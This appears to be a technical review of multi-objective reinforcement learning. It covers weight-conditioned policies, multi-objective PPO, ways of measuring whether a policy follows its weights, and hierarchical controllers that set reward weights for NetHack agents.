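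The keyboard also needs a designer to write its component rewards. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) reduced this dependence by using base policies that an agent had discovered from its own movements. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) extended the idea in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, where the component rewards are patterns that vary smoothly across neighbouring states. An algorithm computes these patterns from data without any rewards. In the item-collection task, their method used data from a random walk and performed nearly as well as the Option Keyboard Basis, which had rewards written for the task.

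Chandrasekar and Machado also tested whether combining learned policies was the best way to use those rewards. They trained one network that could follow any weights. In one version of their agent, the controller passed its weights directly to this network. In the other, it used generalised policy improvement to combine a fixed library of policies from the same network, two for each component reward. The version with the library did worse when there were many component rewards, and the gap widened as their number grew. Chandrasekar and Machado attribute this to approximation errors that build up when the agent estimates the value of every policy and then chooses among the estimates.

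## Can one policy be trained to follow any weights it is given?

In Chandrasekar and Machado's experiment, a weight-conditioned policy did better than a library of policies. It takes the weight vector as input along with the state, and learns to maximise the corresponding weighted sum of rewards. A dungeon character has to walk down corridors and open doors under almost any weighting. A single network can learn these skills once, while separate policies would each have to learn them.

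### The first weight-conditioned networks

Some early work was for users whose priorities change over time, such as a mining company that follows the prices of two ores. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Minecart problem to study this case. The possible weights for the two ores and fuel fall into seven regions, each with its own best behaviour. The paper's network takes an image of the mine and the current weights, and predicts one value per reward for every action. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these values.

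A network trained only under the current weights can forget how to follow earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore used each stored experience twice in an update, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from the earlier ones. They also kept a separate store of whole episodes with widely different vector returns, because a cart that has been collecting only the first ore has little recent experience useful for collecting the second. Among the methods they tested, only this network both adapted quickly to rare, sudden price changes and converged to optimal policies when prices changed regularly.

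*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses behaviour found under one weighting to improve behaviour under others. When the algorithm updates the network for equal weights, it also considers what the network would do under other weights, and scores those behaviours with the equal weights. If the character discovered the middle passage while exploring with a weight of 0.6, the update for equal weights can use that discovery at once. This resembles generalised policy improvement, with the network itself in place of a library of policies.

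### Multi-objective PPO

Many recent systems use a multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a popular algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Training repeats the following steps:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a weight vector at random, usually from a Dirichlet distribution. This is a family of probability distributions over the simplex. With its parameter set to 1, every weight vector is equally likely.
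2. The policy network receives the state and the weights, and the agent acts. The weights stay the same until the episode ends.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts the discounted total that the policy will earn on each component reward. It also receives the weights, because they affect what the policy will do next.
4. For each reward, the algorithm calculates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted.
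5. It multiplies the advantages by the weights and adds them up.
6. It makes actions with a positive weighted advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. PPO keeps this step small by ignoring any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than, say, 20%.

Suppose the critic predicts totals of 4 for exploring and 3 for eating, and after the character moves east the estimates change to 6 and 2. The advantages are 2 and −1. With equal weights, the weighted advantage is 0.5, so the update makes moving east more likely. With weights of 0.2 for exploring and 0.8 for eating, it is −0.4, so the update makes moving east less likely. The network can satisfy both updates only if its behaviour depends on the weights.

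Drawing weights uniformly from the simplex gives the policy little practice near the corners. With n rewards, the probability that a particular weight exceeds t is (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹. With three rewards, some weight exceeds 0.9 in 3% of episodes. With seven, some weight exceeds 0.9 in about one episode in 143,000. A controller that puts nearly all the weight on one of seven rewards therefore relies on the network to generalise from more balanced mixtures.

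A designer can also choose the training weights deliberately. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a simulated truck with rewards covering safety, energy use and the driver's time. They used a form of optimistic linear support to find the weights where the policy probably had the most room to improve. Each episode used either those weights or weights selected earlier, with equal probability. The truck learned a range of trade-offs between driving time and energy, but Pathare and colleagues did not compare their method with random draws, so the benefit of choosing the weights is unclear.

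### Why predict each reward separately?

A critic could instead predict a single number, the weighted total. If both kinds of critic were exact, the policy would be the same, because the separate predictions, once weighted, add up to that total.

Separate predictions of each reward's total can be easier to learn than a single prediction of their weighted sum. At the original fork, the north passage is best whenever exploring has a weight w above 0.7. Its separate totals are always (1, 0), but its weighted total is w, which changes with every draw. A critic with separate outputs has to learn only how the weights change the behaviour, not also how they change the sum. Separate predictions also let an algorithm score the same behaviour under other weights, as Yang, Sun and Narasimhan do.

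There is little direct evidence for this advantage. Abels and colleagues got worse results from a similar network that predicted only the weighted value, but they also trained it differently. A critic may not be necessary. In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) used six costs to train a policy that manages the engine and battery of a simulated hybrid truck. They judged actions by comparing 48 simulated trips with the same weights and route, instead of using a critic.

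The truck had to finish each trip with its battery charge within a narrow band. On a route outside the training set, the policy met this requirement for 26.7 of 32 weightings on average, compared with 5.1 for a weight-conditioned PPO agent with a critic. The gap was much smaller on some other routes and almost disappeared on one.

### Seven rewards for a moving body

In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained weight-conditioned policies to copy recorded human movements, one for a simulated humanoid and another for a two-legged robot. Six rewards measured how closely the body matched the recording: the upper-body joints, the lower-body joints, the feet, the poses of the hands and feet, the orientation of the trunk, and the velocities. The seventh encouraged smoothness by penalising large forces and abrupt changes in the actions.

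These rewards still needed scales set by hand. The penalty for changing actions between steps had a scale of 0.00001 for the humanoid and 1.5 for the robot, which is 150,000 times as large. A poor choice of scales can confine the useful behaviours to a corner of the simplex, as it did at the fork, and training rarely samples the corners.

Every reward also included the same constant bonus for not falling over. Since the weights sum to one, this bonus was the same under every weighting. Without it, the agent could have learned to fall immediately to end the episode before further penalties built up.

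Automatic scaling can change what the weights mean. Suppose an algorithm divides each reward's advantages by their typical spread before weighting them. If exploring has a spread of 10 and eating a spread of 1, equal weights act like weights of 1/11 for exploring and 10/11 for eating on the original advantages. The spreads also change as the policy learns, so the same requested weights can mean different trade-offs at different points in training.

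Rownak and colleagues prove that this distortion leaves the weights unchanged only at the corners of the simplex, unless some of the spreads are equal. When they scaled before weighting in one test, the policy's results barely changed with the weights. They avoid the problem by weighting before scaling, as Alegre and colleagues also do. But this order doesn't put the rewards on a common scale, so the designer still has to do that. This was easier for Pathare and colleagues' truck because every reward was already in euros.

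Training took about five days for each body on one graphics processor, with 8,192 simulations running in parallel. An ordinary PPO policy with equal, fixed weights learned faster and was still ahead when training stopped. Alegre and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with longer training. The extra training is easiest to justify when a designer would otherwise have to retrain after every change of weights.

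### The pirouette

Being able to change the weights after training was useful on the two-legged robot. During a dance, its joints shook more in reality than in simulation, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking without further training. A double pirouette was harder, requiring a high velocity weight at the start to build up enough spin and a higher smoothness weight towards the end to leave the turn without a jolt. Alegre and colleagues found these settings on the real robot in about a day.

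An earlier controller with fixed weights could not perform the move. This is good evidence that adjustable weights are useful on real hardware, but the two controllers also differ in other ways. Alegre and colleagues report that the weights had to vary over time, but they give no measurements of how close the best fixed weighting came.

### Letting a controller set the weights

Alegre and colleagues then trained a controller to set the humanoid's weights 50 times per second while the low-level policy stayed frozen. The controller's task reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded movements from simulated ones. The reward was higher when the discriminator classified the humanoid's movement as recorded. None of the seven component rewards measured this directly. When they trained the low-level policy directly on the discriminator's reward, it ended up producing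 only a few kinds of movement.

The controller raised the tracking weights when the recording included two high punches, and it often raised the velocity weight at the start of a spin. The table compares the controller with equal weights, using the same frozen policy for both.

| Weights | Average joint error | Discriminator score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 10.02° | −18.02 |
| Set by the controller | 9.55° | −15.48 |

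The average joint error fell by 0.47 degrees, or 4.7%. This is a small improvement, but chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it, because the average covers 80,000 half-minute episodes. The scores from a separate discriminator trained for this test also improved. These scores are log odds, so −15.48 corresponds to a probability of about two in ten million that the movement was a recording. The humanoid moved slightly more like a person, but the discriminator could still recognise the simulation almost perfectly.

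The comparison also does not separate the effect of changing the weights during a movement from the effect of choosing better weights. Three of the seven rewards measure joint errors directly, so a fixed weighting that favoured them might also have beaten equal weights. Searching for the best fixed weighting, as Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz did for their racing car, would show how much of the 0.47 degrees comes from changing the weights.

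### Does the policy obey its weights?

A controller can use the weights only if changing them changes the behaviour reliably. Alegre and colleagues showed that the humanoid moved more smoothly when they raised the smoothness weight. They also found that none of the vector returns from 8,192 random weightings dominated another. This second result is little evidence that the policy follows its weights, since shuffling the weightings among the behaviours would leave the set of returns unchanged.

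Hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of returns dominates, has the same limitation. So does expected utility as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes it. For each weight vector, this measure takes the highest weighted return in the agent's set of results, even if the agent achieved it under different weights. It then averages these values over all weight vectors.

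The original fork, with passages worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), shows how misleading this can be. The table compares an agent that always picks the best passage, one that always takes the middle passage, and one that confuses the exploring and eating weights. The reference point for hypervolume is (−0.1, −0.1).

| Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Average weighted return actually earned |
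|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ignores the weights | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Swaps the weights | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The agent that swaps the weights scores 100% on both standard measures, even though it looks for food when it should explore. The agent that ignores the weights scores about 90%. Ambadkar and colleagues instead use "expected utility" for the measure in the last column, which reveals the swap but still overrates the agent that always takes the middle passage.

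De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking each reward with Spearman's rank correlation. They run the agent under many weight vectors, then rank the runs twice, once by the weight on one reward and once by the return on that reward. The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

One test of this used three games with three rewards each: a team battle game (MOBA) and versions of Snake and Tetris. It compared a weight-conditioned PPO agent with two agents that could not see the weights, including an ordinary PPO agent. For each method and game, 30 agents were trained, and the best was run under 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

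| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Hypervolume, weight-conditioned | Rank correlations, weight-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | death 0.52, experience 0.74, tower 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | food −0.16, corpse −0.66, death 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | combo 0.87, drop 0.73, rotate 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO had the larger hypervolume in two of the three games, even though it could not respond to the weights. This agent often did play better, but hypervolume does not measure whether an agent follows the weights. The correlations show that the weights worked well in Tetris. The Tetris agent also began rotating pieces more often when de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotation halfway through a game. In Snake, however, putting more weight on the corpse reward tended to reduce the agent's return on it.

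### How should the correlations be read?

A low correlation doesn't prove that an agent is disobeying. As shown earlier, raising one weight cannot lower the optimal return on its reward if the other weights keep their proportions. But the test vectors also differ in those proportions. Suppose an agent can choose only between the earlier policies E and F, which earn (1, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 3) on exploring, eating and fighting. E is better when

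0.1·w₁ + w₂ > 3·w₃

so the choice depends almost entirely on the balance between eating and fighting. An agent that always chose correctly would have a rank correlation of only about 0.06 on exploring if the weights were spread uniformly over the simplex. Even with two rewards, a perfect agent can score below 1 because of ties. At the original fork it would score about 0.94.

An optimal agent would not show a negative correlation between a reward's weight and its return, except by chance in a small sample. Drawing weights uniformly is equivalent to drawing the exploring weight first and then dividing the rest among the other rewards, independently of that first draw. For any given division, a higher exploring weight cannot lower the optimal exploring return, so the correlation cannot be negative when averaged over all divisions. The result of 0.06 for towers in the battle game is ambiguous,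 but the −0.66 in Snake is strong evidence that the agent was far from optimal for at least some of its weights.

High rank correlations can also mislead, because they ignore the size of the differences between returns. If an agent's exploring return rises steadily from 1.00 to 1.01 as the weight on exploring increases, the correlation is 1 even though the weights have almost no effect, so it is best to look at the returns as well.

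In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide such measurements for a humanoid robot that gets up after a fall. They weighted one reward for saving energy against another for withstanding pushes. The rewards for the basic task kept a fixed influence, so every choice of weights still rewarded the robot for standing up. The table shows results from 1,000 parallel simulations per setting.

| Energy weight | Robustness weight | Energy used | Stayed standing after a strong push |
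|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 J | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 J | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 J | 97% |

Every step moved both results in the expected direction. At equal weights, the policy also beat an earlier method with fixed rewards, which used 550 J and stayed standing 69% of the time. A second policy, for walking, responded just as consistently. As the weight on stride length increased, the average stride rose from 0.42 to 0.79 metres and pushes knocked the robot further off course. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-offs on a real robot, and found that their policies performed about as well as policies trained for individual weightings. Their method is designed mainly for two objectives, the easiest number for keeping the results in order.

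### Preventing collapse onto a few behaviours

Weight-conditioned policies sometimes learn one compromise and use it for every weighting. Ambadkar and colleagues trace part of the problem to the step where PPO adds the weighted advantages. If an action has advantages of 2 for exploring and −2 for eating, they cancel under equal weights and the update has no effect. In their tests, such cancellation removed up to 50–65% of the total size of the advantages.

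D³PO applies PPO's limit to each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. Suppose earlier updates have raised the action's probability by 30%, and the limit is 20%. Because the increase is past the limit, the exploring reward no longer raises the probability, but the eating reward still lowers it. The usual method would leave the probability unchanged.

Cancellation is sometimes correct, because an action that raises one reward exactly as much as it lowers another is neutral under equal weights. Ambadkar and colleagues also note that the order of the two operations makes no difference until the limit takes effect. The case for their change therefore depends more on experiments than on how much signal cancels.

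Their second addition compares the policy's action probabilities under two nearby weight vectors, w and w′, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (D − α·|w − w′|)²

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. |w − w′| is the sum of the differences between the weights, and α is a constant. The penalty is smallest when behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. With a simulated humanoid and two rewards, the complete method reached a hypervolume of 376,000. This fell to 232,000 without the penalty and to 150,000 without the separate limits, and in both cases the policy collapsed to a single trade-off.

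This is good evidence that both changes helped on that task. However, the penalty pushes the agent to behave differently under any two different weight vectors, even when the same policy is optimal for both. This works better for a robot that can adjust its speed continuously than for a character choosing among three passages. The penalty also doesn't specify which way the behaviour should change, so the agent must learn from the weighted rewards to explore more, not less, when the exploring weight rises.

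Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, change the formula instead. To avoid the jumps between corners that weighted sums produce, they use a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation:

score = −τ · log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/τ)

J is again the vector return and z the reference point. When τ is small, the score is close to the original Chebyshev formula with its sign reversed, so higher is better. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each vector of positive weights has exactly one best vector return. That return changes continuously with the weights, so varying them covers the whole Pareto front, not just its corners.

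The algorithm still uses weighted sums internally. At each step, it works out how much a small improvement in each reward would raise the score, and uses these amounts as temporary weights. It then improves the policy for those weights while keeping it close to the previous policy.

On eight tasks with discrete actions, the method had the best average rank of six methods for hypervolume, at 1.75 against 4.25 for a weighted sum. Its lead in expected utility was smaller, at 3.12 against 3.88, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The proofs do not cover neural networks, and neither measure fully shows whether each weighting produced the behaviour it should.

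A controller might be easier to train on top of a policy that responds more smoothly than Liu and colleagues' frozen policy, which switched abruptly, but Kubo and colleagues did not train a controller on top of theirs.

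## How did a controller choosing reward weights perform in NetHack?

In most of the experiments so far, the low-level behaviour was finished before a controller began to choose weights. For NetHack, Matthews and colleagues trained the controller and the low-level policy together, from scratch. In the game, the player descends through many dungeon levels to recover a magic amulet. The levels are new in every game, so an agent can't memorise a route, and a winning game typically lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 turns.

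Matthews and colleagues built on Scalable Option Learning, or SOL, the system in which Henaff and colleagues give each reward its own option.

### One reward per option

Training each option separately would be simpler than training them all together with the controller, but Henaff and colleagues point out that an option may then never reach the situations where it is useful. For example, a character that always starves on the third level can't practise fighting on the eighth.

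Training the controller and the options together is hard to do quickly. A graphics processor is fast when it performs the same calculation for many games at once, but at any moment one game may be running an eating option, another a fighting option, and a third the controller, each with a different policy and reward. Many earlier hierarchical systems processed one game at a time, which was fast enough for tasks that took only millions of steps.

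SOL uses a single network for all the policies. The network receives the observation and a marker for the active policy, and it has three heads, which output the primitive action, the next option and that option's length. The system uses only the first head while an option is running, and only the other two when it is the controller's turn. These additions make the network about 3% larger. The system computes the returns of all the policies in parallel, using masks to keep each policy's steps separate.

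This design made SOL 35 to 580 times as fast as the earlier hierarchical methods that Henaff and colleagues measured. A NetHack run of 30 billion steps took about two weeks on one graphics processor, and would have taken about 16 months at one thirty-fifth of that speed.

Henaff and colleagues also built a small test called TreasureDash, in which a character has 40 steps in a corridor. Pieces of gold worth one point each lie to its right, and a staircase to its left is worth 20 points and ends the game. Collecting gold the whole time earns 20 points, and so does going straight to the stairs. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then turn back to the stairs, which earns 28. SOL came close to 28, while the agents without separate option rewards stopped improving earlier. SOL's controller learned to run the gold option for 16 steps, exactly the time needed to collect eight pieces.

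In NetHack, Henaff and colleagues used the in-game score as the task reward and gave SOL two options, one for score and one for health. SOL scored higher than an ordinary PPO agent that learned from the score alone, and adding a health reward to the PPO agent did not help. A controller whose options all learned from the score did no better than the PPO agents. The gain therefore required both a controller and options with different rewards.

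The controller's choices also made sense. At the lowest experience level, it called the health option 96% of the time. Under that option the character fights monsters that attack it but doesn't look for others, so it gains some experience on the easy levels before going deeper.

### Training each option as if it would never stop

SOL trains each option as if it would run to the end of the episode. If the controller stops it after k steps, the training target for its value is

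r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹·r(k−1) + γᵏ·V

Here V is the network's estimate of what the same option would have earned by continuing from the state it had reached.

Suppose a meal worth 1 point is ten steps away, γ is 0.99, and the controller stops the eating option after four steps. The character hasn't eaten yet, so without the last term the target would be zero whichever way it walked, and the option would learn nothing from the attempt. If V is accurate, walking four steps towards the meal gives a target of about 0.90, and walking four steps away gives about 0.83. The option can therefore learn to approach food even if the controller always stops it before the character eats.

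The last term often describes a future that never happens, because the next option may lead the character away from the meal. The eating option receives no penalty for this, so the controller has to learn that a short call to the eating option is wasted unless it calls that option again.

In return, the options have steadier goals, which matters when the controller and the options are all learning at once. A change in the controller affects which states an option starts in, but not what the option would earn by continuing from a given state. In NetHack, SOL scored lower without the last term, and lower still when every option also had to run for 16 steps, the best fixed length that Henaff and colleagues had found.

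Unlike some earlier controllers, SOL's controller did not end up replacing the option at every step. Running an option once for sixteen steps yields about as much reward as running it twice for eight steps each, so the entropy bonus encourages the controller to keep using a range of lengths.

### From single rewards to weights

Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, or HBS, keeps most of this system but replaces the list of options with one weight-conditioned policy. The controller chooses a weight vector w and a length of 1 to 128 steps, and the low-level policy acts on those weights until the time runs out. Matthews and colleagues give the two policies separate objectives:

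controller: maximise E[Σ γ_Cᵗ · R(t)]

low-level policy: maximise E[Σ γ_Lᵗ · (w₁·r₁(t) + … + wₙ·rₙ(t))]

R is the task reward, and the low-level policy again learns as if the current weights would last for the rest of the episode. The listed discount factor for the main experiment is 0.999, compared with 0.99 in the NetHack experiments of Henaff and colleagues. A reward 128 steps away keeps 88% of its value at 0.999 and 28% at 0.99. Both objectives discount every primitive step, so choosing a long behaviour doesn't by itself reduce the discounting of distant rewards.

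The low-level policy trains on the weights that the controller chooses. Because these weights aren't drawn at random, training concentrates on weightings that seem to help with the task. But if a useful weighting performs poorly at first, the controller may rarely pick it, and the low-level policy may never become good at it. The controller's entropy bonus reduces this risk by keeping some variety in its choices.

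One of the component rewards in HBS, for climbing to a shallower dungeon level, would be a poor goal on its own. If going down a level carried a penalty equal to the reward for going up, an agent that followed only this reward from the start of the game would stay on the first level. Without that penalty, it could collect points by going up and down the same staircase repeatedly. Combined with a reward for exploring, however, the climbing reward can send the character back to look for a branch it passed on the way down.

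SOL can also use the climbing reward, by running a climbing option for short periods. SOL performed best with only two options, one for exploring and one for climbing. The climbing reward therefore illustrates how the design works but doesn't prove that mixtures are necessary.

### Three levels per weight

The controller sets each of five weights to one of three evenly spaced levels. The weights don't have to sum to one, so the possible choices form a grid in a five-dimensional cube rather than points on the simplex.

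If the levels are 0, ½ and 1, the grid has 3⁵ = 243 weight vectors, which give 211 different sets of proportions. One of the other 32 is all zeros and gives the low-level policy no reward. The remaining 31 contain only zeros and halves, and each has the same proportions as the vector with ones in place of the halves. With eight possible lengths, the HBS controller can choose from 1,944 combinations of weights and length, while a SOL controller with the same five rewards can choose from 40 combinations of reward and length. The HBS controller's network need not be much larger, because it can make a separate three-way choice for each weight.

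Henaff and colleagues found evidence that duplicates do little harm. When they gave SOL up to eight copies of useful options in two small tasks, its performance did not change significantly. Adding two irrelevant options slowed learning, though SOL eventually caught up. The duplicates in HBS also differ slightly, since larger weights make the rewards larger relative to the entropy bonus.

The controller can't add just a little climbing to a lot of exploring, because any two nonzero weights in the grid are either equal or differ by a factor of two. The designer has to do this by scaling the rewards instead. Matthews and colleagues multiplied the climbing reward by 100. If each newly seen square earns one point, climbing a level is worth 100 squares under equal weights. It is worth 50 when climbing has half the weight of exploring, which is the lowest nonzero value the controller can choose.

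Even so, the coarse levels worked better than continuous weights. Matthews and colleagues give no scores for this comparison. They explain the result only by citing earlier work in which networks learned better by choosing among categories than by predicting numbers. That work was about value estimates, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

Choosing each weight from three levels instead of a continuous range may also help the controller. A network that outputs a continuous weight usually produces an average and a spread. If the best weight for eating is either 0 or 1, depending on details the network hasn't yet learned to recognise, it can't try both extremes often without also trying many values in between. With three levels, it can give each extreme a probability of one half. The low-level policy also benefits, because it trains repeatedly on the same 243 weight combinations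 instead of slightly different ones each time.

### Exploring instead of scoring

HBS used a different task reward from SOL. The NetHack Learning Environment, which has let programs play the game since 2020, originally measured progress by the in-game score. An agent can raise this score without progressing by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026), an earlier article by the same six researchers, points out that monsters never run out, so an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never finish the game. Skilled human players often kill as few monsters as they can, because gaining experience brings stronger monsters later.

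The article recommends the scout reward, which an agent earns for every square it sees for the first time. The dungeon is finite, so an agent that kept earning this reward would, in theory, eventually explore the level where the game is won. A bonus for winning would then give it a reason to finish. For now, the scout reward measures how much of the dungeon an agent sees, which is related to winning but not the same thing.

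Matthews and colleagues used it both as the task reward and as one of the five component rewards:

| Component reward | Earned for | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | Seeing new squares | It is the task itself |
| Climbing | Moving to a shallower level | The character can retreat or reach another branch |
| Armour | Improving armour class | Better armour protects the character |
| Food | Eating | Starvation is a common cause of death |
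| Experience | Gaining experience, mostly by killing monsters | A stronger character can survive deeper levels |

The rewards weighted in the last two columns sometimes conflict. A character that eats whenever it can will waste time, and one that fights whenever it can may die early. The controller can set these weights to zero when they are not useful.

The agents could also use every key in the game, which most earlier agents could not. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* had found that the usual interface made many basic actions nearly impossible, because agents couldn't see open menus or easily select an item. With the full set of keys, a few presses can cover a long stretch of the game even without options. For example, the agents learned to type 9, 9 and s, which lets a character wait and heal for 99 turns.

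### What 40 billion steps produced

Matthews and colleagues compared HBS with SOL and with two ordinary PPO agents, one trained only on the scout reward and the other on a fixed sum of several rewards. They trained each method five times, for 40 billion steps per run.

HBS learned more slowly than the others at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps, an eighth of the way through training, and finished with the highest scout score. A controller with many more choices to learn about would be expected to start slowly. In an experiment of 2 or 3 billion steps, which is very long for most hierarchical systems, the simpler methods would have scored higher.

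The lead over SOL was probably modest. On the chart comparing the two methods after 40 billion steps, the labelled scores run only from 3,200 to 3,600, so the methods differ by at most a few hundred points.

The agents differed more clearly in where they went. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch with an entrance on the second, third or fourth level. The Oracle is on the main branch, between the fifth and ninth levels. One level below the Oracle, a staircase leads up to another side branch, Sokoban.

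| Agent | Gnomish Mines | Oracle | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, scout reward only | Fewer than half of games | Rarely | Almost never |
| PPO, fixed sum of rewards | Much more often | Rarely | Occasionally |
| SOL | Much more often | Often in some runs, rarely in others | Occasionally |
| HBS | Much more often | Often | About twice as often as the next best |

The first PPO agent probably learned to always go down. If it missed the entrance to the Mines, it never went back to look. The fixed sum corrected this, but the agent still tended to neglect the main branch. SOL favoured one branch or the other, depending on the training run, and generally did not learn to move between them. HBS was the only method that visited both branches often.

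This is better evidence for changing the weights than the scout score alone. An agent can reach the Mines with a fixed preference for climbing, but to explore both branches it has to climb at some times and descend at others. SOL's controller could in principle also alternate between exploring and climbing, but it did not do so consistently. This suggests that mixtures made the useful behaviour easier to learn, but it doesn't show that they are the only way to produce it.

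"Often" is relative here, because the Oracle chart only goes up to 30% of games and the Sokoban chart to 6%. Both places are early in the game, so HBS was still a long way from winning.

### How strong is the evidence?

Five runs per method is reasonable given the compute required, but it leaves considerable uncertainty. The shaded bands around the results show one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval from five runs would be almost three times as wide. HBS led on both the scout score and the visits, so its advantage is believable, but the size of that advantage is less certain.

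The comparison with a fixed sum of rewards is weaker. Matthews and colleagues did not try most of the 81 possible combinations, so a better fixed combination might have narrowed the gap. They are also inconsistent about which combination they used. They mention only the scout and climbing rewards when describing the results, but their table of settings also includes a food reward.

Another way to check this requires no further training. The low-level policy in HBS already accepts any of the 243 weight vectors, so the trained policy could play whole games under each one to show how well the best fixed vector does. Any remaining advantage for the controller would come from changing the weights during play. The test would be imperfect because the policy learned alongside a controller that kept changing the weights.

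Matthews and colleagues did not test any other hierarchical method because they could not feasibly run one for billions of steps. The speeds that Henaff and colleagues measured make this a fair reason to leave out most methods. But they had already built a fast version of one, HiPPO, in which all options learn from the task reward, and it had done no better than ordinary PPO on the in-game score. Leaving out the Option Keyboard is more serious because it also lets a controller mix rewards. A comparison on a smaller task would have been feasible and could have separated the benefit of training everything together from the benefit of mixing rewards.

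HBS was also tested only in NetHack. SOL had already succeeded in small dungeon tasks and in a maze where the character must first move away from its goal, so these were obvious places to try HBS next. The HBS results depend on five hand-written rewards with hand-set scales for one game, and another game might not have an equally useful set.

The journal version reports the same method, results and settings as the preprint by Matthews and colleagues, so it doesn't provide a second test of the method. It adds a note that the controller chooses from a discrete set of weightings, and a cover page that describes measuring progress in NetHack as "somewhat subjective" and the visits to early landmarks as probably the best known.

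### Agents that have finished the game

Both versions also state that no artificial agent had ever beaten NetHack, which is no longer true. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. It played through a terminal and wrote its own software to read the screen, carry out routine actions and keep notes. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reported another win, at the software-testing company Antithesis.

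GPT-6 Astra got much further than HBS, but it had read about NetHack before it played and could consult the source code, while HBS began with no knowledge of the game and learned from rewards. GPT-6 Astra's victory shows that an agent can finish NetHack without a controller of reward weights, but not whether such a controller improves an agent that has to learn the game from scratch.

Newer work on training NetHack agents also uses other measures. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language agents on changes in the in-game score and evaluates them with a progress measure from BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. That measure estimates progress from records of human games. Neither number can be converted into a scout score, so these results don't show whether a newer training method outperforms HBS on the task HBS was built for.

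## Does the gain in NetHack come from exploration or from long-range planning?

HBS beat both the ordinary PPO agents and SOL in NetHack. Matthews and colleagues tested the traditional explanation, that a controller helps an agent act on distant consequences, and concluded that the benefit comes from exploration instead. Their evidence against the traditional explanation is stronger than their evidence for exploration.

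### What the usual case for hierarchy predicts

Suppose the NetHack character turns back to look for a branch it has passed, and this leads to many new squares 1,280 steps later. An ordinary agent makes 1,280 decisions in that time, and the training algorithm has to determine which of them led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. A controller that keeps each weight vector for 128 steps makes ten decisions. Henaff and colleagues motivate hierarchy by noting that high-level actions last longer, so the controller's task has fewer steps.

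Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, list credit assignment as one of the main benefits of hierarchy, along with exploration and the reuse of skills in new tasks. They expect hierarchical agents to learn from less data but typically reach somewhat lower final performance, because a limited set of options may exclude the best behaviour.

HBS showed the opposite pattern, starting slowly but reaching the highest final score. This is evidence against the usual case, but it isn't conclusive, because having to learn about many weightings could have hidden any early benefit to credit assignment.

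### Changing how far ahead the controller looks

Long-range planning here means learning to act for rewards that arrive much later, since neither PPO nor HBS plans by simulating possible futures. The discount factor γ determines how much those later rewards count. A reward 1,280 steps away keeps 53% of its value at γ = 0.9995, but less than 0.001% at γ = 0.99.

Matthews and colleagues trained PPO and HBS with different discount factors for 8 billion steps, with five runs per setting. PPO's score rose steadily as they increased γ to 0.9995, so distant rewards matter in NetHack. Above that value its performance collapsed, probably because the returns became too noisy. A higher discount factor gives uncertain future rewards more weight in every return. If each step's reward had independent noise of the same size, the variance of the return would be 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward,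 or about 50 times at γ = 0.99, 1,000 times at 0.9995 and 5,000 times at 0.9999.

In the HBS runs, the low-level policy's discount factor stayed at 0.999 and only the controller's varied. The score changed little and peaked at around 0.999. Even with the controller's discount factor close to 0.99, HBS beat PPO with a discount factor of 0.9995.

This is good evidence that HBS doesn't need a controller that gives weight to rewards thousands of steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away loses more than 99% of its value.

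However, the long-range planning may come from the low-level policy instead. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a reward 1,280 steps away keeps 28% of its value, and the rewards it learns to maximise include one for exploration. A useful test would be to lower the low-level discount factor to 0.99 and leave the controller's at 0.999. If the controller can provide long-range planning, HBS should perform almost as well as before.

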